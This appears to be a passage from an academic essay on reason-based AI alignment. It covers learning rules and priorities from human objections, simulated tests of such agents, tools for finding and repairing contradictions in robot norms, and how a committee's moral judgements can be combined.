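Jahn and colleagues rank the new rule above every rule that was triggered. Only the privacy rule was triggered here, so reporting foreseeable harm now takes priority over protecting private information.

The new rule goes well beyond the case that prompted it. Suppose another patient tells the assistant that she has started smoking again. Harm to her health is foreseeable, so the assistant must now report it despite her privacy. The advisor almost certainly had serious and immediate danger in mind, but "it was foreseeable" doesn't express that. This is the problem of choosing how general a rule should be, and it is worse here than in an interview because nobody asks a follow-up question before the rule takes effect.

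In a new version of his message, the first patient again writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself, but now asks the assistant not to intervene. This triggers all three rules. Reporting the risk is incompatible with both protecting his location and following his wish. The report rule defeats the privacy rule, but there is no priority between the report rule and the wish rule. This leaves two proper scenarios, one containing only the wish rule and the other only the report rule.

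In the scenario with the wish rule, the assistant respects the patient's wish and reports nothing. Oddly, it also has no duty to keep his location private, because the report rule still defeats the privacy rule, just as the manager's order still defeated the lunch invitation. Nothing in this scenario would forbid the assistant from passing his location to an advertiser.

No priority yet settles whether the patient's wish or the duty to report comes first, so Jahn and colleagues let the assistant choose between the two acts, perhaps by estimating how serious the danger is and whether intervention would work. If the assistant follows the wish, an advisor who thinks reporting should come first could object, and the report rule would then rank above the wish rule. But by then the patient might be injured or dead. When mistakes can do this much harm, advisors should go through such conflicts as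 hypothetical cases before anyone uses the system.

### Priorities that nobody stated

The update also creates priorities that the advisor never considered. Suppose the robot childminder has one rule for keeping the house quiet when the baby is asleep and another for putting Jon to bed at eight. One evening it follows both. Hugo objects that it should also have given Jon his medicine, because a dose was due. The robot adds the medicine rule and ranks it above the other two, since both were in the scenario it acted on.

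None of the three acts got in the way of the others that evening. Hugo objected that the robot had left something out, but he did not say what matters more. A week later the baby is ill and has finally fallen asleep, and Jon screams whenever he has to take his medicine, so the medicine rule and the quiet rule conflict. The robot gives Jon the medicine because the stored priority defeats the quiet rule. Without that priority there would be two proper scenarios, and the robot could recognise that it needed to ask. Nobody has judged this conflict, but the theory contains an answer that looks like one a parent has given.

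Ranking the new rule above every triggered rule, as Jahn and colleagues do, produces even more of these unjudged priorities, but it can also reduce the number of objections needed. Suppose the robot can do only one of three things: answer the door, comfort Jon or take a burning pan off the stove. It has rules for the first two but no priority between them, and it answers the door. Gita objects that it should have dealt with the pan. The update by Baum and colleagues ranks the new pan rule above the door rule only. The next time all three things happen, the robot may comfort Jon while the pan burns, and Gita has to object again. The update by Jahn and colleagues ranks the pan rule above both other rules after her first objection, so she doesn't need to make a second.

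A better update would combine the two. The agent would rank the new rule X → φ above a triggered rule δ only if W ∪ {φ} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ), meaning that the circumstances ruled out doing both acts. Gita's objection would then place the pan above both the door and Jon, while Hugo's would create no priorities. The reason model already has a similar restriction, since it compares the stated reason only with factors that favour the other side. The update would still assume, as the dog shelter's decision did, that the reason given was enough on its own.

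None of these updates can resolve one kind of conflict. Suppose the robot has time for any two of three things before bedtime: giving the medicine, reading a story and phoning the children's grandmother. It reads the story and makes the call, and Hugo objects that the medicine was due. Even if the robot now ranks the medicine rule above the other two, {story, call} is still a proper scenario. The medicine rule would defeat the story rule only if giving the medicine left no time for the story, and there is time for both. The same holds for the call, so the robot can make the same mistake the next evening. Hugo's judgement is that the medicine shouldn't give way to the story and the call together, which an order over sets of rules could represent but an order over single rules can't.

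### Tests with a programmed advisor

Dargasz built an agent that learns from objections and tested it in a simulated bridge world. The objections came from a program acting as the advisor, not from a person. The advisor's built-in theory, which the agent was meant to learn, consisted of the rescue rule, a rule against pushing anyone off the bridge, and the priority for rescue. Dargasz first trained separate neural networks to deliver packages, rescue people and recognise moves that would push someone off the bridge. The agent then received feedback over 100 runs of the simulation and learned exactly the advisor's theory.

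Dargasz then ran 1,000 test episodes. The agent delivered its package in all of them. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent carried out a rescue in every one. It pushed someone off the bridge in the 44 episodes where the two moral rules conflicted, and in no others. The agent therefore did exactly what its theory required, though many people would question the pushing.

For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent using a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which calculates how large the rewards for moral behaviour must be for the best strategy to be an ethical one. In 1,000 test episodes, the second agent also delivered every package. Someone was in the water in 874 episodes, and it rescued people in all of them without pushing anyone. It had learned that it could let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the drowning person in time, and it had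 learned to wait where people tended to fall in. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell, which largely explains why it made fewer rescues.

The agent trained on rewards did better if judged only by results. Dargasz replies that its success depended on details of the simulation, such as how long people take to drown, which the advisor was assumed not to know. Someone who doesn't know whether there is time to wait can reasonably put the rescue first. To show that the learned priority doesn't depend on such details, Dargasz made drowning and pushing random. A collision on the bridge had a 50% chance of knocking the person into the water. Each of the next tests began with the conflict already present and ran for 1,000 episodes.

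| Chance of drowning at each time step | Times the agent pushed someone in | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

The agent reasoned the same way every time, as intended, but in the last test it pushed people in more often than it completed a rescue. Dargasz accepts that this result may make people resent the priority, though she still considers it sound for an advisor who doesn't know the odds. The priority is harder to defend for an advisor who can see the results and might want it to depend on the chance of success, as urgency did in the case of the kidney transplant that would probably fail. The agent can't learn such a condition through the feedback procedure, because an objection can only add a rule about acts or a fixed priority.

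The tests also showed that an agent and its advisor can share a reason theory and still disagree about what it requires. The advisor expected the agent to stay off the bridge while someone was on it. The agent had learned only not to push anyone off, so it still went onto the bridge and could walk up to the person. When several people were in the water, the advisor wanted the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the agent went to the nearest person, who was sometimes someone it had just pushed in. The advisor objected in such cases, although the agent already had the right rules in the right order. Dargasz's agent ignores these objections because applying the update would require it to rank a rule above itself. With a human advisor, it would be better to treat repeated objections like these as a sign that the two sides understand an act differently.

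A further test separated knowledge of reasons from practical skill. Dargasz moved the place where people fell into the water, and the agent kept going to the old one. It made only 99 rescues, although someone was in the water in 396 episodes. After Dargasz replaced the network for rescuing, the agent found the new place and rescued people reliably, with no change to its reason theory. This supports keeping reasons separate from skill, since advisors don't have to repeat their reasons every time the surroundings change.

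A programmed advisor is a very favourable test of the learning procedure because it monitors every episode, applies the same judgments throughout, and names the reason in exactly the terms the agent uses. People forget what they assumed, word their reasons too broadly and give different answers on different days. Jahn and colleagues plan studies with human overseers, but how much of this success would carry over is not yet known.

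### Reasons that nobody has to state

The reason-based agent did nothing until somebody had fallen into the water, because its only reason to help was that a person was drowning. An advisor could add rules one at a time, such as one about people who stagger close to the water and another about slippery ground. Muskalla (2025), in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, proposes deriving such rules automatically, on the principle that if a situation is a reason to act to end it, then anything about to cause that situation is usually a reason to prevent it. Muskalla calls these derived reasons anticipatory.

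In the main example, a dam shows signs of weakness. If it bursts, it will flood the villages below. Suppose an advisor has supplied only one rule, that danger to the villagers favours rescuing them. The rule "if the dam is weak, that favours reinforcing it" follows if three conditions hold:

- The weakness would actually cause the danger. If the dam is going to hold, or if an attack is what will destroy it, then nothing follows from the weakness.
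- Reinforcing the dam would prevent the danger. Without this condition, the weakness would equally be a reason to go fishing.
- The act in the original rule aims at ending the danger. Rescuing the villagers does.

Muskalla includes the third condition because of rules like "if children are nearby, that favours slowing down". A car slows down to avoid hitting the children, but without the condition it would also acquire a reason to keep children from coming near the road.

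Muskalla checks the conditions with a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. In the example, the dam bursts if it is weak and certain unobserved conditions are met, and the villagers are in danger if it bursts. A program can change the value of a variable and calculate what else changes. If the dam weren't weak, the villagers would be safe, so the weakness is a cause of the danger. To test the other two conditions, Muskalla adds a variable for each act and checks whether the danger fails to arise or fails to last.

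The check for the third condition is too lenient because it only tests whether the act ends the state, not whether ending it is the point of the act. For example, the rule "if you have an outstanding promise, that favours keeping it" passes because a promise is no longer outstanding once you keep it. Now suppose a friend is about to ask you for a promise, and you would agree. Changing the subject would prevent the promise. All three formal conditions hold, so the friend's coming request counts as a reason to change the subject. But outstanding promises aren't something to be avoided, and the rule only concerns what to do once you have made one.

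Asking the advisor one more question would prevent this mistake: "Would it be better if this situation had never come up?" People would say yes about drowning and no about promises or children near the road. The program could store the answer with each rule and derive anticipatory reasons only where the answer is yes. This would still save a lot of work, because a single rule about the end of a causal chain can produce rules for many of the steps leading to it.

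The derivation needs a correct causal model, and Muskalla has so far worked it out only for deterministic models. In practice nobody knows whether a weak dam will burst, so the first condition needs a version for probabilities. Muskalla also leaves open how anticipatory reasons fit into a priority order. They can't simply take the rank of the rule they come from, because if steadying someone who staggers near the water ranked as high as rescuing someone who is drowning, the agent would push a person off the bridge to prevent a fall that might never happen. Advisors would still have to judge such conflicts themselves.

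## Finding and repairing contradictions

When several people add judgements to one structure over months or years, some of those judgements will eventually clash, but not every clash is a fault. In the bridge example, the reasons for waiting and for rescuing conflict whenever the agent can't do both, and priorities exist to settle such conflicts. If the theory has no priority between the two rules, it has a gap, and somebody needs to say which rule takes priority. The theory contains a contradiction if it ranks each rule above the other, and somebody then has to take back or qualify an earlier judgement.

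### Two advisors at the bridge

Suppose the agent has both rules and no priority, and it waits while someone drowns. An advisor called Kira objects that it should have rescued the person, and the agent ranks the rescue rule above the wait rule. The next time the conflict arises, the agent knocks the bystander into the water on its way to the rescue. Another advisor, Leo, objects that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. Under the update by Baum and colleagues, the agent adds Leo's priority and keeps Kira's, so the order now contains both

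wait < rescue and rescue < wait.

The background facts are again W = {OnBridge, Drowning, ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue)}. The definitions then give the result in four steps:

1. Both premises are in W, so both rules are triggered in every scenario.
2. W and Rescue together entail ¬Wait. The rescue rule is triggered and ranks above the wait rule, so the wait rule is defeated in every scenario.
3. W and Wait together entail ¬Rescue. The wait rule is triggered and ranks above the rescue rule, so the rescue rule is defeated in every scenario too.
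4. Binding(S) is therefore empty for all four scenarios. A proper scenario must equal its set of binding rules, so the empty scenario is the only proper one.

The only extension contains just what follows from W, so the agent has no duty to wait, no duty to rescue, and no duty to do one or the other. On the disjunctive account, it did have that last duty when there was no priority at all. Since nothing restricts its next step, it may carry on with its delivery, knock the bystander in and leave the other person to drown, which Kira and Leo would both condemn.

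Further objections don't help. The agent is now acting on the empty scenario, which contains no rule for the update to rank below the advisor's, and the procedure never removes a priority. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, and for their first implementation they plan to have a program give all the feedback from one consistent theory. Kira and Leo haven't produced a default theory, because the order has to be strict and their two priorities together would rank each rule above itself. A program that doesn't check for this will keep calculating.

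The contradiction doesn't affect other rules, because it is in the order and not in the facts. If the theory also contained the rule Drowning → CallForHelp, the agent would still have to call for help. Strict constraints fail in the opposite way. Dargasz points out that an agent with zero tolerance for both pushing and drowning may have no permitted action left in a dilemma.

Contradictions can also involve several rules. One person may rank rule A above B, another B above C and a third C above A. No two of them disagree about the same pair, but if the rules call for acts that exclude one another, all three rules are defeated. Majority voting can create such loops even when every voter is consistent. Before storing a new priority, a program can follow the existing priorities upward from the new priority's higher-ranked rule. If they lead to its lower-ranked rule, the new priority would close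 a loop. The cautious response is then to suspend the priorities in the loop and seek help. For Kira and Leo, this turns the contradiction back into a gap, and the agent again has to wait or rescue.

### Precedents that disagree

In the reason model, a new decision must keep the case base consistent, which means that no two opposing sets of factors each rank above the other. If the case base already contains even one inconsistency, every possible decision fails this test, because adding a decision cannot remove the inconsistency.

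Inconsistent decisions are common in everyday life. Ilaria Canavotto gives an example in her paper in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). A teacher gives Ann extra time for her homework because she will be at a conference all week. Two days later, the teacher refuses Bob extra time, though he will be at a conference on Thursday and Friday. Bob complains, and it isn't obvious what the teacher owes him or the next student who asks.

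Horty had suggested a weaker test for such situations, and Canavotto worked out its consequences in 2022. A new decision must not add any inconsistency that the case base doesn't already contain. If inc(Γ) is the set of inconsistent pairs in the case base Γ, a new case c passes when

inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

In the robot childminder example, suppose Hugo doesn't know that Gita let Ines go out because she had been indoors all day, despite school, a cold and supper. One evening Jon has been indoors all day, the only factor against going out is school, and Hugo keeps him in "because there's school tomorrow". Gita's decision ranks {Indoors} above {School}, but Hugo's ranks {School}, and every larger set that contains School, above {Indoors}. His decision contradicts four of the 56 priorities that Gita's decision fixed, and the other 52 still stand.

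| Factors in the next request | Letting the child go | Keeping the child in |
|---|---|---|
| indoors all day, school tomorrow | allowed | allowed |
| indoors all day, friend waiting, school tomorrow | allowed | not allowed |
| indoors all day, school tomorrow, storm coming | not allowed | allowed |
| indoors all day, friend waiting, school tomorrow, storm coming | allowed if the reason includes the friend | allowed if the reason includes the storm |

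In the second row, the only possible reason for keeping the child in is school. That decision would rank {School} above {Indoors, Friend}, which contradicts Gita's decision. Hugo's decision does not support this ranking because no friend was waiting for Jon. Keeping the child in would therefore create a new inconsistency, so the robot must let the child go. In the third row, letting the child go would rank {Indoors} above {School, Storm}. This contradicts Hugo's decision, and Gita's does not support it because there was no storm that evening, so the robot must keep the child in. An inconsistent case base can therefore still require a definite decision, and can require opposite decisions in different situations.

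The test only requires comparing the proposed decision with earlier cases, not every pair of sets. An earlier case conflicts with the proposal if it had the opposite outcome, its reason is also present in the new case, and the proposed reason was present in the earlier case. An earlier case supports the proposal if it had the same outcome, the proposed reason includes the earlier one, and every factor against the proposal in the new case was also present in the earlier case. Canavotto proves that a decision fails the test exactly when some earlier case conflicts with it and none supports it. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of sets, whereas checking 50 past cases for each side takes at most 150 comparisons.

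The other main results show that the weaker test is a sensible guide:

- If the case base is consistent, the weaker test and the original one accept the same decisions.
- In every situation at least one decision passes, however inconsistent the case base is.
- Nobody is ever required to decide for both sides. Either one side is required or both are permitted.

Consistent duties can come out of inconsistent cases. To explain how, Canavotto, in the volume by Maranhão and colleagues, considers the strongest possible decision for each side, the one that cites every factor in that side's favour. A side must win if an earlier case supports its strongest decision and no case supports the other side's. If both have support, as in the first row of the table, the model drops both requirements and permits either decision. Canavotto acknowledges that this builds consistency into the idea of obligation.

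The result is much better than the deadlock at the bridge, but the original disagreement remains. A child in the first situation may go out or stay in depending on which parent answers. Canavotto suggests ranking one permitted decision above another if fewer cases conflict with it and at least as many support it. But simply counting cases favours whoever decides most often. If Hugo refuses ten times out of habit, his refusals are hardly ten separate pieces of evidence about what matters.

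### Checking rules automatically

Engineers who write rules for robots and medical devices have built tools that search for contradictions. Many of them use a rule language called SLEEC, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express. A rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", often with a deadline and with exceptions introduced by "unless". In one well-known example, a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

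The word "unless" is hard to formalise when a rule has two exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) explains that earlier work read "A unless B" as "A or B". The curtain rule could then mean either "open or undressed or distressed" or "(open or undressed) and (open or distressed)". If the user is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, the first statement is true and the second is false. Neither statement captures the last exception, because both are true when the user is undressed and distressed, even if the robot leaves the curtains closed. The paper instead nests the exceptions and gives each one its own response.

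An "unless" clause determines which consideration takes priority within a SLEEC rule, but SLEEC has no priorities between rules. If two rules apply at once and require incompatible responses, the robot can't comply with both. A conflict that would be ordinary in a reason theory is therefore a fault in a SLEEC rule set, and someone has to repair it.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method for finding such faults. It translates the rules into logic and gives them to a satisfiability checker, a program that either finds a way for a set of statements to be true together or proves that there is none. In N-Check, a solution is a timeline of events, and each kind of fault requires a different search.

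| Fault | What the program looks for | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| conflict whenever the rule applies | a timeline that triggers the rule and obeys all the rules | none exists |
| conflict in particular situations | a history that breaks no rule so far but makes a violation unavoidable | one exists |
| redundancy | a timeline that breaks this rule and obeys all the others | none exists |
| excessive restriction | a timeline that obeys the rules and includes something the system should be able to do | none exists |
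| insufficiency | a timeline that obeys the rules and includes a harm people want to prevent | one exists |

Conflicts that arise only in particular situations are easy to miss. Suppose a robot has to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but another rule forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after some other event. If that event happens five minutes after the call, the robot still has five minutes to open the curtains once the ban ends. If it happens ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban lasts until the deadline and the robot can't follow both rules. Time limits can also combine to restrict the robot too much. Stakeholders may want it to stay with someone who has fallen for at least 30 minutes. But if one rule makes it call for support within 10 minutes and another makes it leave within 15 minutes of the call, it can stay for 25 minutes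 at most.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on nine systems, including a robot that dresses people, a drone that treats diseased trees and a system that directs patients in an emergency department. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote the 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. N-Check still found 20 conflicts in particular situations, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 cases of insufficiency, all of which they accepted as real. They dismissed six other warnings, all about insufficiency. These add up to 68 accepted faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and a later paper gives 40 for the same number of rules, so the total is uncertain. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system could observe, so it isn't surprising that the manual review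 missed them.

The stakeholders then repaired the faults. Of their changes to the rules, 60% added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged several. More than half of the faults were insufficiencies, for which a new rule is the obvious remedy, and a single system for self-driving cars accounted for 20 of the 52 added rules, so we can't conclude from these figures that people usually repair contradictions by adding rules. The people who wrote and repaired the rules were also co-authors of the paper, though they hadn't developed the method.

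N-Check found no rule that conflicted with others every time it applied, partly because it treated all events as unrelated. For example, a rule that mutes notifications when the battery is low doesn't logically conflict with one that sends the user a warning until someone adds that a muted device can't deliver warnings. The theory for the bridge needed the same kind of information, ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue). *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to suggest such relations for the same nine systems. The model proposed 103, but most of the stakeholders who reviewed them accepted only 53, so its suggestions were useful only after people had filtered them. Once the researchers added the accepted relations, the checker found 13 more faults. Six were rules that could never be triggered without breaking another rule,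 and the rest were redundancies.

The paper also recommends repairing conflicts first, because they hide other faults. If one rule requires B whenever A happens and another forbids B, A cannot happen in any timeline that satisfies the rules. Every harm that involves A then looks impossible, and every other rule about A looks redundant.

More thorough questioning can produce more contradictions. In another experiment from the same paper, a lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through everything that a robot for people with dementia could do. They wrote 57 rules and checked them by hand, but 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies remained. A philosopher and a psychologist worked without guidance on a different system. Their 19 rules had no conflicts or redundancies, but they covered less of what the system could do, which makes consistency easier. The second pair later used the systematic method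 together with the checker on the dementia robot, wrote 26 rules and resolved every fault it found. With the checker, the work took at least twice as long as with the systematic method alone.

### Explaining a contradiction to the people who caused it

Lawyers and ethicists need to understand the report of a fault before they can repair it. LEGOS-SLEEC, the program that runs N-Check, originally listed the value of every condition at every moment of a conflict, which overwhelmed users. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a version that lists only the conditions mentioned in the conflicting rules, which removes more than 80% of the values. For an insufficiency, this version also points to existing rules about the same events.

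Four people tried the old and new versions: a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All of them understood and resolved faults faster with the new one. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and individuals differed greatly. On one conflict, someone using the old version finished sooner than both people using the new one. The new version also completes words as people type, which saves time regardless of how clear the report is. The list of related rules helped when it was short, but with more than about four rules it was little better than reading the whole set.

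Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a language model to explain conflicts between rules. Their checker reports a conflict as a string of events and clock ticks. From this, the model describes a situation in which the conflict arises, names the rules involved and suggests two repairs. In a small test, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair each set of rules, in which the researchers had planted conflicts. Without the model, each group resolved two of the four conflicts. With it, each group resolved all four, and one group needed only half the time.

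Both studies measured how quickly people removed a fault, but not whether the repaired rules still expressed what the experts thought. Deleting either of two conflicting rules removes the conflict, even if the deleted rule matters more. The language model adds another risk, because people often accept a fluent but wrong statement of their own view, as Hall and colleagues found with their altered surveys. Before accepting a suggested repair, people should see some cases in which it changes the verdict.

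It also helps to record why each rule is there. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) link every rule to a goal, and each ethical goal to the value and the law or standard behind it. In their example, a patient being monitored outdoors by sensors restricts consent to partial monitoring. One rule now forbids the outdoor tracking and another requires it to continue. The links lead back to the patient's control over consent and to the monitoring of vital signs, so people can discuss those instead of the rules' wording.

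Silva Junior and colleagues also separate "hard" ethics, such as safety, which people may not trade away, from "soft" ethics, such as autonomy and privacy, which they may. This distinction would narrow the possible repairs, but it is difficult to draw. In their own example, data-protection law requires consent, as does respect for autonomy. Calling autonomy negotiable also sets a priority, which stakeholders should have a chance to reject.

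### Four repairs

Kira or Leo can resolve their contradiction by withdrawing a judgement. Leo may not have seen the person in the water, for example, and may agree once he hears about it that the agent was right to go. Someone can then delete his priority. This is safe only if the program has stored who gave each priority and in what situation, since a third advisor may have given the same priority for a better reason.

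Leo may instead have noticed something that Kira's case lacked. Suppose the water was so rough that day that anyone who fell in would probably have drowned. The theory can keep both judgements by adding an exception in the form of a variable priority:

- ⊤ → wait ≺ rescue
- RoughWater → rescue ≺ wait

If the second rule ranks above the first, rescuing takes priority in calm water and waiting takes priority in rough water.

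A third repair is to split a factor that covers too much. Suppose an adult was on the bridge when Kira objected, and a small child was there when Leo objected. "Someone is on the bridge" can then become two premises, each with its own wait rule, and the rescue rule can rank above the wait rule for adults and below the one for children. Splitting works for case bases too. If Jon had an exam the next day and Ines had ordinary lessons, replacing "school tomorrow" with two factors makes Hugo's decision consistent with Gita's. However, somebody has to describe all the earlier cases again, and the records may not mention exams.

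Adding an exception and splitting a factor let both people keep their judgements, so these repairs are easy to overuse. Any two situations differ somehow, so someone determined to avoid a contradiction can always find a difference to write into the rules. The best way to check whether the difference matters is to ask about a new case that differs from the old one only in that way. For example, if Leo would still want the agent to wait when the water is calm, the weather was not his reason.

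Sometimes neither advisor gives way and they can find no relevant difference. They can then accept the contradiction, either by keeping both judgements and applying Canavotto's test or by suspending both priorities. This is reasonable if the conflict is rare and both outcomes are tolerable. It is harder to defend if similar people will get different treatment and know about it, as Bob did.

### Reflective equilibrium

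Such repairs aim at a state that John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called reflective equilibrium. People begin with judgements about particular cases and with principles that seem to account for them. When a judgement and a principle clash, they revise whichever they find less credible after thinking it over. They continue until their judgements and principles fit together, though a new case may create another conflict. In the wide version of the method, which Norman Daniels developed, people also consider rival moral theories and scientific findings about people and societies.

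A consistency checker can find contradictions, but it can't determine which of the conflicting claims should be withdrawn. Withdrawing either Kira's judgement or Leo's leaves a consistent theory, but the two resulting theories give opposite verdicts at the bridge. Two of the students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed about Julie and Mark also became consistent in opposite ways, one by dropping the condemnation and the other by dropping the principle about harm.

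Critics of the method, such as Richard Brandt, object that judgements don't become credible by fitting together. People who start from prejudices and make them consistent still have prejudices. Suppose every member of a hospital committee believes that patients with a criminal record should always be last in line for a kidney. The committee's rules and past decisions could agree perfectly, so N-Check would find no conflict. Its search for insufficiency could expose the problem only if somebody listed the treatment of these patients as a harm, which nobody on this committee would do.

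Defenders reply that Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. Such judgements plausibly deserve some initial trust. The wide version of the method also exposes people to arguments that may unsettle a shared prejudice. These are good replies, but they depend on how people formed their judgements and what they compared them with, and consistency contributes little to either. So the hospital committee would gain more from interviewing patients with criminal records than from running the checker again.

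Making a theory consistent can make it worse. If Kira is right and Leo is wrong, the contradictory theory contains one correct priority, and a repair that deletes hers leaves none. The disagreement was also evidence that one of them had made a mistake or noticed something the other had missed. Whoever repairs the theory should keep a record of the withdrawn judgement and the reason for withdrawing it, because a later case may show that it was right.

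## Combining the reasons of several people

Kira and Leo contradict each other about the same priority, so anyone who compares their judgements can see the problem. A group can also end up with a contradictory theory even when every member is consistent and the group adopts only what most members believe. The group's options then depend partly on what its members disagree about.

### Where people disagree

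A clinic that uses the therapy assistant has an ethics committee with three members, Mina, Noah and Olga. They discuss the patient who writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself.

Mina thinks the assistant should report this because harm is foreseeable. Noah agrees that it should report, but only because the clinic promised to tell the patient's family about any crisis. They share no reason for this verdict. Noah doesn't believe that an adult's risk to himself is a reason for others to step in, and Mina gives the promise no weight because the patient never agreed to it. Olga accepts the same reasons as Mina, that foreseeable harm favours reporting and that confidentiality counts against it, but she ranks confidentiality higher and concludes that the assistant shouldn't report.

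| Where the disagreement lies | Example | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| the facts | whether the patient means what he wrote | evidence |
| whether a fact is a reason | Mina and Noah on foreseeable harm | test cases that differ only in that fact |
| the priority | Mina and Olga on harm and confidentiality | an exception both accept, or a group decision |
| the verdict alone | two people with the same reason theory choose different acts | an agreed way of choosing, such as drawing lots |

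The last kind is possible because a theory without a priority can have two proper scenarios, and each person may pick a different one. People may also understand an act differently, as Dargasz's agent and its advisor did.

Combining people's answers is most promising when they disagree about facts, because there is a truth to find. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to a fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that the median keeps getting more reliable as a group grows if people judge independently, are equally competent, and are each less than 50% likely to guess too high and less than 50% likely to guess too low. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, and three colleagues who have read the same patient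 file, for instance, don't judge independently.

People can also agree on every statement and still differ about which statement supports which. Cariani (2013) makes this point with abstract statements in *Aggregating with Reason(s)*. Suppose two nurses at the clinic both believe that the danger is serious and that the clinic ought to report it. One infers the duty from the danger. The other trusts the clinic's reporting policy and infers from it that the danger is serious. If the clinic abandons the policy, only the nurse who relied on it has a reason to reconsider. A questionnaire that recorded only their opinions, and not the links between them, would give identical results for both.

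### Majorities that contradict each other

Another patient writes a similar message, but the clinic has promised his family nothing. The committee agrees that the clinic should report if and only if foreseeable harm is a reason to report and a reason to report danger outranks confidentiality. Noah denies that harm to oneself is a reason to report, but he can still answer the question about priority. He thinks a genuine reason to report would outrank confidentiality.

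| | Foreseeable harm is a reason to report | A reason to report outranks confidentiality | Reporting is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | yes | yes | yes |
| Olga | yes | no | no |
| Noah | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for reporting and a majority rejects the verdict that follows from them. If the committee builds a reason theory from the majority answers about reasons and priorities, the only proper scenario contains the report rule, so the assistant must report even though two of the three members think it shouldn't.

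List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this a discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed the same pattern in courts. Most of the judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant's conduct would have broken it, yet most may also find the defendant not liable. This can happen because the majorities don't consist of the same judges.

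List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of at least two people who judge two independent statements, the combined statement that both are true, and its denial. They want the group's judgements to be complete (it accepts each statement or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No method always achieves this while meeting three conditions:

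- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual judgements, provided each person's own judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements on that statement, and depends on them in the same way for every statement.

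The committee's answers show why for a group of three. "Harm is a reason to report", "a reason to report outranks confidentiality" and "reporting is not due" each have two supporters. A method that treats all people alike and all statements alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept that reporting is due. But that implies that harm is a reason to report, which the group has rejected. Changing the number of votes needed makes no difference.

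Allowing different thresholds for different statements doesn't help much either. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) restates a later theorem about methods by which a group judges each statement separately and adopts any complete set of judgements that all its members share. According to the theorem, copying one person is the only such method that always yields a consistent and complete result once the statements have enough logical links between them.

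Combining numerical answers one quantity at a time can also produce inconsistent results. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List give the example of three economists who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each economist's estimates are consistent, but the medians are not. The median output per worker (106 thousand euros) times the median number of workers (26 million) is 2,756 billion euros, while the median total output is 2,900 billion.

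A group that gives reasons numerical weights is slightly better off. If weights simply add up, averaging the members' weights and then adding them gives the same result as averaging the members' totals. But Dietrich and List point out that averages mean little when people's scales are arbitrary. Someone who multiplies all their weights by ten keeps the same verdicts but gains ten times the influence on the average. Members would first have to agree on what a weight of 5 means, and it is hard to see how they could check that they use it the same way.

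### What each way of voting gives up

The committee can escape the dilemma by voting on the reasons first and letting the verdict follow. It then decides that the assistant must report, and it can explain why. But this overrules the majority on the verdict, and such a vote can even overrule everybody. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. The sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim wins two votes to one, and the group must make a sacrifice that all three workers oppose.

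Voting on reasons also gives people an incentive to misstate which reasons they accept. Olga believes that harm is a reason to report, but she doesn't want the assistant to report in this case. If she votes against the reason, only Mina supports it and Olga gets her verdict. The theory then omits a reason that two members accept, even in cases where Olga would have wanted it to count. Dietrich and List prove that if at least three linked issues are at stake, some opportunity to gain by voting dishonestly exists under any method that always gives consistent results, treats people equally and is neutral between rival sets of judgements. Whether people do so depends on how much they know about others' views and how much they care about answering honestly.

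It also isn't always clear which statements should count as the reasons. Mina may be sure that harm matters and use that to decide when to report. Someone else may be sure that reporting would be wrong in this case and conclude that harm can't matter that much. List and Pettit accept that whether a statement is a premise depends on how people reason, so a group has to agree on which statements are the reasons before it can vote on them first.

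The committee could avoid all of these arguments by voting only on the verdict. Reporting would lose two to one, and the outcome would have majority support. But the committee would have no agreed reason to give the patient's family if he were injured and they asked why nobody had told them. The assistant also couldn't use the vote to decide about a later patient who endangers someone else, because Olga's and Noah's objections have different implications in that case.

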